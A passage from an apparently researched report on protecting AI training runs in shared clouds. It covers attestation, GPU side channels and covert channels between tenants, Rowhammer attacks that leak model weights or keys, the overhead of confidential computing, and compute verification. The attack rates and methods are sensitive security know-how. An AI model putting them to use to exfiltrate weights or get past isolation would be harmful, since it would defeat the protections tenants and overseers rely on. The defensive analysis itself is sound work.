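Intel's scheme has moved fastest. The Ritual essay found that Intel's tools were not yet available, but by September 2026 Sakurai described them as shipping. The alliance has made less progress. zkVerify (2025), one of its members, describes a public registry in which several members check and sign every entry. When the Ritual essay appeared, outsiders could not yet query that registry. Verifying each processor required sending people, which would be slow for a cluster of thousands of servers.

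According to the essay, Microsoft signs a statement that a CVM is running in Azure, while Google did not offer an equivalent for its ordinary CVMs but was working on one. The time a signature takes hardly matters to a training job that runs for weeks. Sakurai cites about half a second for a physical TPM.

All these schemes rely on the owner to protect the site. An insider who steals the key of a listed chip can forge reports that pass verification until the owner withdraws its endorsement of the chip. If the cloud company manages the virtual machines, it also runs and certifies a software version of the TPM, so the tenant has to trust the company. Rezabek and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because they expect the company to protect its reputation. A state laboratory would vouch for itself in the same way. The proof would confirm that a company's job is at the laboratory, but it wouldn't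 protect the job from the laboratory's staff. A tenant could still use the proof to refuse a site in a hostile country.

The schemes identify the CPU but not the GPU. Identifying the CPU is probably enough to stop the attack that uses a borrowed NVIDIA report, because a genuine CVM exchanges keys directly with its own GPU.

### Guards, seals and supply-chain checks

Proof of Cloud is only as good as the physical security behind it, and there is little public evidence of how strong that security is. Published descriptions list guards and access controls but not how often test intruders get past them. MITRE calls physical controls essential but notes that attestation cannot provide evidence of them. Tenants therefore have to rely on audits, contracts or visits.

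Tamper evidence could help at sites without a trusted cloud company. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining attestation with sealed enclosures and records of intrusions, and the alliance's registration process uses tamper-evident radio tags. Neither their paper nor Sakurai's reports a test of such measures against a skilled attacker. Technicians in a large cluster also regularly open servers to replace faulty parts, so a broken seal would often have an innocent explanation.

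Battering RAM warns that an attacker could also alter a memory module during manufacturing or shipping. Under Intel's scheme, owners record the permanent identity of each processor they buy and reset a machine's identity when they sell it, so that an old endorsement no longer works. But this inventory does not cover memory modules, so it would not reveal an interposer hidden in one. Sakurai and Rezabek's team both leave supply-chain tampering out of their threat models, so an owner has to inspect the memory separately.

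## What one tenant can learn about or do to another

Unlike an administrator or a technician, another tenant starts with no control over the machine, so it can spy on or interfere with its target only through the hardware or software they share. Tenants share most closely when they use the same GPU, where the main barrier between them is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG).

### What MIG divides and what it leaves shared

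MIG can split a data-centre GPU between up to seven tenants. According to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), each partition gets its own computing units, memory controllers, memory channels and section of the L2 cache, which all the computing units on a chip normally share.

This division defeats the standard cache attack, in which a spy fills part of the cache and then checks whether the victim's data has displaced its own. Earlier researchers had carried out that attack on GPUs without MIG. Gu and colleagues confirmed by experiment that programs in different MIG partitions cannot displace each other's data.

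Other parts of the GPU stay shared. MIG's isolation guarantees do not cover the PCIe link to the CPU. *PAGE404* cites earlier work that found the partitions also share a cache of address translations, the records of where each program's data sit in memory. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found leaks between partitions through parts of the chip outside the computing units, and linked one leak to changes in clock frequency.

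### Two tenants on one GPU

Gu and colleagues looked for leaks in the L2 cache, which NVIDIA says MIG protects. They put a victim and a spy in separate partitions of an H100. When the victim's program repeatedly started new work on the GPU, one type of memory read in the spy's partition took about 0.7% longer. Memory barriers, commands that make earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin, caused the delay because barriers in one partition affected the whole cache. The spy needed only a clock that any GPU program can read to measure the delay.

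The delay is tiny but occurs often. A single request to GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, started about 19,000 pieces of work, and the timing pattern differs between models. A classifier using three-second recordings identified which of 20 language models the victim was running with about 94% accuracy. For GPT-Neo, the researchers could also tell the exact number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in an answer 97.4% of the time. Two cooperating programs could pass up to 1,570 bits per second from one partition to the other.

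The attack worked equally well on the newer H200. On the older A100 and A30, cooperating programs could still communicate, but the spying failed because starting work on those GPUs does not trigger a barrier. The second generation of MIG therefore leaks more than the first in this respect. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and asked for a three-month embargo, which it lifted in October 2025. A victim could hide the timing of its work by adding random barriers, but these could slow the work considerably.

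NVIDIA also plans to combine MIG with confidential computing, so that several tenants could each have a protected part of one GPU. Gu and colleagues could not test the combination because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver. If the cache behaves the same way in that mode, the hardware would prevent the operator's software from accessing a tenant's memory, but another tenant on the same GPU could still observe the timing of that tenant's work.

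*PAGE404* found faster leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins an Arm-based CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GH200 has 256 counters that track how often the GPU uses each region of CPU memory, and the driver moves busy pages into the GPU's own memory. MIG does not divide these counters between tenants. The tenants also share the driver, because each has only a container. NVIDIA's vGPU software would give each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver, but it does not support Arm.

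Both the counters and the driver can carry a signal. Two cooperating programs in different partitions passed about 8,500 bits per second through the counters with 1.5% of the bits wrong, and 15,500 bits per second with about 5% wrong. The driver carried 8,100 bits per second, but only about half of the attempts succeeded.

A spy could also learn about a victim that did not cooperate. By measuring how long the driver took to move the spy's own pages, the researchers identified which of 20 language models the victim was running with up to 94% accuracy. They did about as well with 25 ordinary GPU programs. Accuracy was 89% for 25 programs that ran only on the CPU. A tenant could therefore reveal something about its work through the GPU's driver without using the GPU. For one small Google model, the researchers estimated the number of tokens it processed with an average error of 4.6.

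These accuracy figures probably overstate the danger to a real tenant, because the spy chose from a list of programs the researchers had recorded in advance, mostly on the same machine. When they trained the classifier on recordings from one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, accuracy for the 20 language models fell to 72%. A model that a ministry had built in private would not be on the list, although a spy might recognise the public model it was based on. An attacker also has to be placed on the same GPU as its target. *PAGE404* cites earlier research in which attackers shared a machine with a chosen victim in public clouds.

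NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. The second reason does not apply, because the attack works through the counters and the driver and does not need a shared NVLink connection. The first is stronger, since the researchers did not read a victim's prompts or weights from the outside. But a cooperating program on the victim's side can leak 8,500 bits per second, which is not coarse. A foreign intelligence service could use even the coarse signal to learn when a ministry is using a model and roughly how long its answers are.

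To close both leaks, NVIDIA would have to divide the counters between partitions, which presumably means changing the chip. It would also have to keep the driver's work for one tenant from delaying its work for another. Virtual machines may not be enough, since MIGraine, a study that *PAGE404* cites, found leaks between MIG partitions even when each tenant had its own virtual GPU.

Spying of this kind may also be hard to detect. Some published detectors rely on the GPU's performance counters, which MIG keeps separate for each partition, so they would probably miss a spy in another partition. This could make it harder for cloud companies to meet the American rules at Level 4, under which unrelated tenants may share a machine but the company is expected to monitor for attempts to cross the boundary.

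### Separate GPUs in one server

Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the channels inside the chip, but GPUs in one server still share links and memory. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) used delays on NVLink to pass more than 70,000 bits per second between two GPUs, with an error rate of 4.78%. The leak also crossed between virtual machines on Google Cloud, where they spied on a 3D graphics program with accuracy scores above 88%. An operator can block this by never letting untrusted tenants share NVLink, which is the principle in NVIDIA's reply to *PAGE404*.

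Another attack did not need NVLink. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave two tenants separate GPUs in a server with shared main memory. One tenant, the spy, repeatedly timed its GPU's reads of its own data from that memory. The reads slowed down when the other tenant's GPU wrote to many different pages. Writing repeatedly to a few pages at the same transfer rate had little effect.

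The researchers traced this to the IOMMU, the hardware that translates the memory addresses a device uses and limits which parts of main memory the device can reach. A GPU that writes to many pages forces the IOMMU to look up many addresses. Those look-ups appear to compete with the spy's reads for the memory controller. The signal disappeared when the researchers switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on.

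The leak crossed between processes, containers and user accounts. The published tests did not cover virtual machines, but two virtual machines on one server can also share a memory controller. Cooperating programs could use the leak to pass 20 bits per second with few or no errors. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong.

A spy working alone could infer how long a language model's answers were. The rank correlation between inferred and true lengths reached 0.99, and it stayed high for models from three developers with up to 14 billion parameters. This result applies only when the spy can tell where one request ends and the next begins, which was possible in six of nine fresh runs with the three larger models. When requests came a second or less apart, they merged and the method failed. The researchers had also set the length of each answer in advance. When a model stopped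 on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

Song and colleagues also tried to detect when a model refused another tenant's request, which would reveal that the tenant had asked for something the model treated as forbidden. The method relies on some models using far fewer words to refuse a request than to answer one. Its balanced accuracy reached 0.955 with a small Qwen model, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was unreliable with Llama 3.1 and failed with Mistral, which mostly answered the forbidden prompts at full length.

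Both kinds of spying also needed the server's memory to be busy. A spy can create that load, but the operator could notice it. When the task was only to sort answers into short, medium and long, the timing method did no better for most models than a simple measure of activity.

A production service seems much harder to spy on. The models that leaked were too large for the GPU or set up as if they were, so they kept part of their data in main memory and wrote to it steadily. The researchers also attacked an unmodified system built from vLLM, which serves language models, and LMCache, which moves some of their working data to main memory. It writes in short bursts, and in four configurations the spy did no better than guessing. They also found no leak when the victim wrote less than about 2 gigabytes per second on average, though they treat that threshold as a rough guide.

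The researchers did not attack a training run, but they name large checkpoint writes as steady traffic of the vulnerable type. A spy might therefore learn when a run saves its weights, but not what the weights contain.

Two defences reduced the spy's accuracy to roughly chance. In a server with two CPUs, the operator can assign tenants to different memory controllers. A victim on the spy's own controller delayed the spy's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on the other controller. Alternatively, the victim can write to a constant number of pages, whatever it is doing. With 256 mebibytes of this padding, balanced accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.47, even for a spy that had retrained against the defence. The overhead of padding in a production service is still unknown.

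NVIDIA's confidential mode might also weaken the leak, because it relies on bounce buffers, and Song and colleagues found no signal when data passed through one. They did not test confidential mode itself. Switching off the IOMMU would also stop the leak, but it would remove a barrier that protects the host from a compromised GPU.

### How much a covert channel could carry

If an attacker rents one MIG partition of a GH200 and its target rents another, a 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds to cross between them at 8,500 bits per second. A terabyte of model weights, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 30 years.

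| Experiment | What the tenants share | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Main memory | 20 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Gu and colleagues | One H100 | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 160 years |
| *PAGE404* | One GH200 | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years |
| *NVBleed* | NVLink | 70,000 | 0.004 seconds | 3.6 years |

These times leave out the extra data needed to correct errors in some of the channels. A terabyte of weights would not fit in a fraction of a GPU, so a smaller model is a fairer test. A model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 22 days to transfer on the GH200. Two kilobytes of code, enough to describe some training techniques, would take less than two seconds.

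A covert channel requires a cooperating program on the victim's side that can already read the secret. An attacker might plant one in a software library that the victim installs. If the victim's job has an ordinary internet connection, the program could probably send the data out that way much faster. Covert channels therefore matter most for jobs whose outside connections the tenant has closed, as a government might do for classified work. For such a job, theft of a key is a much more realistic danger than theft of large weights. An attacker that has also copied the encrypted weights from shared storage could then use the key to decrypt them.

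### Memory corruption

Unlike timing leaks, Rowhammer attacks can both alter the victim's data and let the attacker read it directly. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even if those rows belong to another tenant.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated an attack that flips bits in the memory of NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies rent out. The attack flipped only eight bits across the four memory banks tested, but a single flipped bit could reduce an AI model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware (*New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*).

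In 2026, researchers used Rowhammer bit flips to take over whole machines. Two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, let an ordinary GPU program reach the CPU's memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), they work only if the IOMMU is off, as it is by default in BIOS settings.

A third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on. It flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which record the memory that each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory, including other users' data. The researchers stole secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library, leaked a language model's weights and altered code to cut AI models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. They also gained full control of the host.

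The 30-year estimate doesn't apply to an attacker with this kind of access. The attacker can read the weights directly, without needing a cooperating program on the victim's side to signal them bit by bit.

*GPUBreach* did not test MIG. Each MIG partition has its own memory channels, so a tenant that tried the attack would probably damage mainly its own data. Tenants that take turns on an undivided GPU do not have this protection.

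GPUBreach also assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer. On these cards it can slow programs by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. The team found two cloud companies that left it off by default.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that ECC is not a sufficient defence. With ECC off, the attack flipped between about 73,000 and 378,000 bits per gigabyte on four related cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With ECC on, it caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on an A6000. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. A hostile tenant could therefore keep interrupting everyone else on the card.

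*GPUThor* also reports gaining control of the host while ECC was on. The preparation took about four days and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The test assumed that the GPU had only one tenant, so it did not show that an attacker could steal another tenant's data from a card with ECC on.

The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA asked them not to disclose it until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice. The researchers suggest stronger error correction and memory chips that track how often programs use each row. Meanwhile, operators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

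### Whether training GPUs are vulnerable

All of these successful attacks targeted cards with GDDR6 memory. The GPUs in large training clusters, such as the H100 and B200, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and none of these papers demonstrated a comparable attack on it. *GPUHammer* found no flipped bits on an A100, which has HBM. *GPUThor* used a stronger method and found none on an A30, which also has HBM. That method also failed on several newer cards with other types of memory.

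This is encouraging for training clusters, but the evidence is thin. The A100 and A30 belong to an older generation, and neither team reports a test on an H100 or a B200. Attack methods also improve quickly. The number of bits flipped per gigabyte on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in just over a year. Newer HBM corrects some errors inside the memory chip, which makes flips harder to see but does not rule them out. *GPUBreach* interprets NVIDIA's July 2025 notice as suggesting that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected. A tenant with an H100 should probably still treat Rowhammer as possible, although it has not been demonstrated on that GPU.

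### An ordinary software flaw

An attacker may be able to reach other tenants through software flaws alone. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in its Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to a GPU. An attacker could use a malicious container to exploit the flaw and run code with full control of the host. If only containers separated the tenants on that server, the attacker could then read or change the others' data and models, even if each tenant had its own MIG partition.

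NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. An operator could remove it with an update, which is much easier than repairing a leak built into a chip. Before the update, however, an attacker could gain far more from the flaw than from any of the timing channels, and with much less effort.

If the tenants had run in separate virtual machines, an attacker who broke out of a container would have controlled only its own virtual machine and would have needed a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach another tenant. Tenants who share a GH200 through MIG can only have containers, so they lack this second barrier.

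### If each tenant rents whole servers

Most of these attacks on other tenants, including those in *Behind Bars*, *PAGE404* and the host-memory study, fail if each tenant has its own server, because the attacker has nobody else there to observe. NVLink could still be a problem in rack-scale machines, where it connects GPUs in different servers. *NVBleed* did not test such a rack, but a similar leak seems possible if the operator does not partition the links between tenants.

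Rowhammer and container flaws remain a danger within a tenant's own servers. For example, if a ministry runs two jobs on the same machine, a malicious library in the less sensitive one could take over the host and reach the other.

A hostile tenant who controls the host might also put the next customer at risk by altering the firmware before returning the server, or might use the host to attack the management network. A bare-metal tenant controls the host from the start, without any exploit, so the operator's clean-up between tenants matters most on bare-metal servers.

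## What it takes to protect a large training run

Renting whole servers stops most attacks by other tenants, but a tenant that also distrusts the operator needs confidential computing. How much confidential computing slows a large training run depends mainly on how it affects traffic between GPUs.

### The cost on one server

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with two Intel CPUs and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job with confidential mode on and off, using the same GPUs and identical disks, so any large difference in speed should come from the protection. They did not test whether the protection withstands an attack. Their company, Confidential.ai, works in confidential computing and has an interest in showing little slowdown. The slowdown they report for training is not small, which makes that result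 more credible.

Confidential mode had almost no effect on calculations inside a GPU. The slowdowns occur when commands or data leave a chip. Each command from the CPU to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45 because it travels over an encrypted path. Encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10 to 18% and raised the delay for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user had been told that performance would not degrade because the hardware encrypts at or near full speed.

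Inference can avoid most of this overhead. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can take nearly 200 separate commands, which software can bundle. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per token, protection made each token take 2.4 times as long without bundling and 4% longer with it. A well-configured model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

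Those figures depend on careful tuning. On a single GPU, a standard version of one popular serving program lost 34 to 39% because the GPU waited for each token to travel back to the CPU. The large model lost about 14% when its answers were only 256 tokens long. NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5% in its own inference test on the newer B300, so its advertised "up to 98%" of normal performance describes the better cases.

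Training is harder to protect with little overhead, because the GPUs must exchange results throughout every step. Asad and Grunseid trained a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. The bf16 format stores each number in 16 bits, and FP8 stores each in 8.

| Model, on eight B200s | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase |
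|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| The same model, FP8 | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

If the bf16 figure for the dense model held at every scale, protection would increase a run of one million GPU-hours to about 1.13 million. A 30-day run would take 34 days on the same number of GPUs.

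The FP8 result is weaker evidence. Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger loss to communication taking up more of a shorter step. But the unprotected FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step, although FP8 normally speeds up training, so the FP8 job may have been badly tuned. Their advice to use bf16 for confidential training is sensible on this software, but the 24% figure may not apply to a better FP8 set-up.

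They attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs but don't publish a breakdown of a step. This is possible, but if NVLink loses at most 18% of its bandwidth, slower transfers alone can lengthen a step by 13% only if the unprotected job already spent about 60% of its time waiting for transfers. Many short messages and the slower commands could also explain some of the slowdown.

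The dense job also split every layer of the model across all eight GPUs, so the GPUs had to communicate constantly. In the inference tests, splitting a model across four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss. A training job that splits its model differently might therefore lose less than 13%, though the mixture-of-experts job did so and still lost 11%.

### Why a run on many servers could lose more

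Meta's training jobs of more than 100,000 GPUs would each fill at least 12,500 eight-GPU servers, and traffic between servers takes a different route from traffic within a server.

Normally, a network card reads data straight from a GPU's memory and sends it to a GPU in another server, a technique NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks this. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed the technique as incompatible and did not include it among the features it might enable in a future release. Asad and Grunseid found it still blocked on the newer driver they used in 2026.

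Data sent between GPUs on different servers have to go through the confidential virtual machine (CVM) on each server rather than directly. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts them in a bounce buffer, and the driver in its CVM decrypts them. That CVM then sends the data over the cluster network to the other CVM, which encrypts them again for its own GPU. The network lies outside the protected area, so the two CVMs also need to encrypt the data they send over it.

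The link between CPU and GPU is the likely bottleneck. In Asad and Grunseid's main transfer test, it carried about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Adding more CPU threads did not help, because the software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single CPU core. In a separate comparison, transfers to the GPU ran at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. On a single server, the slow link hardly matters because the weights stay in GPU memory once loaded.

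A rough calculation shows how much it could matter on many servers. Suppose each server trains its own copy of the 41-billion-parameter model on different data. After every step, the servers must combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights that each has calculated. At two bytes per number, the gradients come to 82 gigabytes per server, or about 10 gigabytes per GPU. With the usual way of combining them, every GPU sends about 20 gigabytes and receives as much.

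At 10 gigabytes per second, those transfers would take about two seconds if both directions could run at once and four if they had to run one after the other. At the lower speed, each direction would take about six seconds. If a protected step of 15.8 seconds took four seconds longer, a run that needs a million GPU-hours without protection would need about 1.4 million, instead of 1.13 million.

The actual overhead could be lower than in this example, because training software is designed to send gradients while the GPUs are still calculating, and a job that processes more data per step exchanges gradients less often. But confidential mode makes it harder to send and calculate at the same time, because a GPU often has to wait for a copy that would otherwise run in the background. A job that splits one copy of the model across several servers would also send much more data than the job in this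 example.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, and NVIDIA tested only inference. The 13% is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to an estimate for a large run that splits its model the same way.

Confidential mode also takes away tools that engineers use to make training faster. NVIDIA's profiler cannot trace what a GPU is doing, because the trace might leak protected data. The usual GPU timers can return negative values, so software that relies on them to choose the fastest method may choose badly. The tenant would also have a harder time finding a slow GPU, which can hold up all the others in a run with thousands of GPUs.

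### Bringing the network card inside

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard meant to let a device read and write the private memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) directly, without a bounce buffer. The CVM first establishes trust in the device on the PCIe link, then lets it into the protected area. A related standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the traffic on the link and guards against someone who taps the wires.

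Protection depends on every device along the data path. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, both the CPU and the GPU must support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Training across many servers also requires support in the network card. Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers to become possible again when a CVM can admit both the GPU and the network card, but their system did not yet have the necessary hardware and drivers in June 2026.

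If TDISP and IDE were extended to the network card, the tenant would have to trust the card. Attestation would need to cover its firmware, and a flaw there could expose traffic that only the CVM and the GPU can read today. TDISP and IDE also protect data only inside the server, so the card or the tenant's software would still have to encrypt data sent over the cluster network.

### A protected rack

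NVIDIA's other approach is to enlarge the protected area. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA describes the rack as a single security domain that spans all the processors and the links between them. The trade publication VentureBeat reports that it "encrypts every bus" and calls it the first rack-scale system to protect CPUs, GPUs and NVLink together.

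If the claim holds, nine times as many GPUs as in a protected Blackwell server could exchange data over encrypted NVLink without a bounce buffer. A model that now needs several servers might fit in one rack, and its heaviest traffic would stay on NVLink.

The largest runs, however, need many racks. NVIDIA connects racks over InfiniBand or Ethernet networks, but promises protection only "across the full rack-scale platform". The same page mentions a national AI system in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 382 racks of 72. A training run on all of them would send traffic between racks at every step, and the tenant would still need a fast way to encrypt that traffic.

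NVIDIA also promises "near-native performance" at rack scale, but its 98% figure comes from inference on the older Blackwell generation. A rack-wide training job could lose less performance than Asad and Grunseid's did if Rubin encrypts NVLink more efficiently, or more if the job spends a larger share of its time on communication.

The timing is uncertain too. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), partners would start to offer the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in the second half of 2026. In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to more systems. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the earlier Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and two smaller Rubin machines with Intel-compatible CPUs, but not the Vera Rubin NVL72. NVIDIA described encrypted NVLink for Blackwell months before its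 software supported it, so a tenant should check the supported configurations before planning a run around the new rack.

### Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD

Some of the largest AI developers train on several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 survey of public documents by the blogger elsiejang1, found that only NVIDIA's chips appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself.

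| Accelerator | Protection that elsiejang1 found | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | A protected mode on the chip, with attestation | Support for large-scale training on Hopper |
| Google TPU | Secure start-up and a hardware root of trust on the seventh generation; CVMs on the CPU | A protected mode on the chip, as of October 2025 |
| AWS Trainium | Isolation through Amazon's Nitro system; attestation before software decrypts the weights | Memory encryption on the chip |
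| AMD Instinct | A TDISP connection to a CVM on an AMD CPU | A TEE on the GPU itself |

The Google entry is based on a statement by a company representative at an industry workshop in October 2025. The representative added that Google might put the feature on its roadmap if demand grew. Google may have made progress since then. Google DeepMind's safety framework of May 2024 had already listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level for model weights.

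Memory encryption is a questionable test, because the H100 does not encrypt its memory either. A better test is whether the chip itself keeps the host out and can prove its state to a remote tenant. Amazon's approach should still protect a customer from other tenants and ordinary administrators, because Nitro isolates the customer's machine from the rest of the cloud. But Amazon designs Nitro and Trainium and also operates the cloud, so a tenant that distrusts Amazon as a company would have no separate chip maker to rely on. The same applies to a tenant that trains on Google's TPUs.

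A developer without a protected accelerator can place a confidential virtual machine (CVM) between the chip and the outside world. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now Irregular, described this fallback in 2025. The accelerator then depends on the CPU's protection, and elsiejang1 notes that the designers did not consider the approach completely secure.

When a company uses mixed hardware, its model weights are only as safe as the least secure system that holds them. It could restrict its most sensitive model to NVIDIA's chips, but would then lose much of the flexibility of buying from several suppliers.

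### Whole servers, racks and networks

A tenant can also reduce sharing by renting whole racks, without encrypting anything inside the machine. This leaves few GPUs idle in a large training run. A run that needs 10,000 GPUs fits into 139 racks of 72 with eight to spare. A 100-GPU job would need two racks and leave 44 GPUs idle, so whole servers are a better unit for smaller jobs.

Confidential training tends to require whole servers. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its design for protected containers require the operator to assign all the GPUs in a server to a single confidential virtual machine if a job uses more than one GPU. A large training job in confidential mode therefore normally has dedicated hardware as well, so it is partly misleading to compare the two as alternatives.

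A tenant with exclusive use of its servers and their NVLink connections usually still shares the cluster network and storage with others, and both carry valuable data. Some training methods divide the weights among servers, which send them to one another during each step. Someone who can read that traffic could collect the weights without access to any server.

The operator can divide a shared network in software or give the tenant its own switches. Dividing the network is cheaper but depends on correct settings in every switch and on the security of the system that manages them. With separate switches, a mistake in another tenant's part of the network can't expose the training run's traffic. The management network needs to be isolated just as carefully.

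Separate storage helps for the same reason, and encryption with the tenant's own keys limits the damage if the separation fails. But without confidential mode, the operator could still take the data or the key from the server's memory during training. If each server had its own key and could decrypt only what it needed, someone who broke into one server would get less data.

Hardware still passes from one tenant to the next. By default, NVIDIA's driver requires a reset when a GPU moves between NVLink partitions, but that reset does not clean the server's drives or firmware. A training tenant may keep its racks for weeks, so full handovers are rare and thorough cleaning adds little to the cost.

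Repairs complicate isolation. When a server fails in the middle of a run, the operator may replace it with a spare that another tenant used the day before. The failed server may also leave the building with the tenant's data on its drives. A tenant that rents dedicated racks should therefore ask whether the spares are dedicated too, and what the operator does with broken parts. If the job runs in confidential mode, each spare should have to pass attestation before it receives a key.

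The table compares the main arrangements by what the tenant still shares and whom they stop.

| Arrangement | What the tenant still shares | Other tenants | Operator's software and remote administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One protected GPU in a shared server | CPUs, main memory, network, storage, site | Blocks direct access; timing leaks remain | Largely stopped, apart from flaws and side channels |
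| Whole servers, without confidential mode | Network, storage, management systems, site; NVLink in some racks | Stops attacks that need the same server | Not stopped; bare metal reduces their access |
| Whole racks, without confidential mode | Network between racks, storage, management systems, site | Also stops attacks over NVLink | Not stopped |
| Whole racks with separate networks, storage and keys | Site, power, the operator's staff | Stops most technical routes | Cannot read stored data without the keys, but can reach data in use |
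| Whole servers in confidential mode | Network, storage, management systems, site | Stops attacks that need the same server; encrypted traffic and files stay unreadable | Largely stopped, apart from flaws and side channels |

None of these arrangements reliably stops a physical attack, a malicious supplier or an operator who cuts the power.

The last two arrangements work best together because separate networks and storage reduce the number of people who can attack the job, while confidential mode limits what the operator's administrators can see. ANSSI recommends nearly the same combination.

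NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal option, launched in October 2026, lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in someone else's data centre and manage the software themselves. NVIDIA says this keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. Sina lists CoreWeave and Microsoft among the cloud companies that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, though not necessarily this option.

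The right choice depends on whom the tenant distrusts. A ministry that trains on a cluster run by its own cleared staff mainly needs to keep other tenants out, and using whole racks with separate networks does that without slowing the GPUs. If the same ministry rents from a commercial operator, protection from a dishonest administrator may justify confidential mode's performance loss of 13% or more. A company that trains at another country's state laboratory could accept the same loss and still have no technical protection from the laboratory's technicians.

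## What attestation can prove about how compute is used

In confidential mode, the operator cannot tell a regulator or treaty body what job a tenant is running. A TEE can partly make up for this by giving the verifier signed evidence directly, but evidence about one job reveals little about the rest of the cluster.

### What the operator can still see

An operator that suspected an undeclared training run could not inspect a confidential job's memory or read the GPU's performance counters. The tenant could not easily help, because its own software faces the same limits on profiling and fine timing that Asad and Grunseid ran into. To give a verifier a detailed trace, the tenant would have to switch the GPU to a debugging mode, and the GPU would then fail attestation.

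The operator still has its business records, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as usable for monitoring today. They show how many chip-hours a customer used, which chips, how the chips were connected, and how much power and network bandwidth they used. Most of this data remains available under encryption because the operator measures it from outside the chip. But software that tries to recognise training also uses measurements of how busy a GPU's cores and memory are, which the host can no longer read.

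*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total computation twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. The companies would calculate this total by multiplying the chips' peak speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed actually used), the seconds of use and the number of chips. For a confidential job, the operator knows every term except utilisation, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. Unless the tenant supplies a utilisation figure that someone can check, the operator's records give only an upper limit on the job's total computation.

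### Proof that approved code ran

A TEE lets two parties who distrust each other agree on a program before either hands over any data. Each encrypts its data so that only the agreed program, on specific hardware, can read it. The hardware runs the program and releases a signed result. A government could use this to test a company's model without receiving the weights or revealing its questions to the company.

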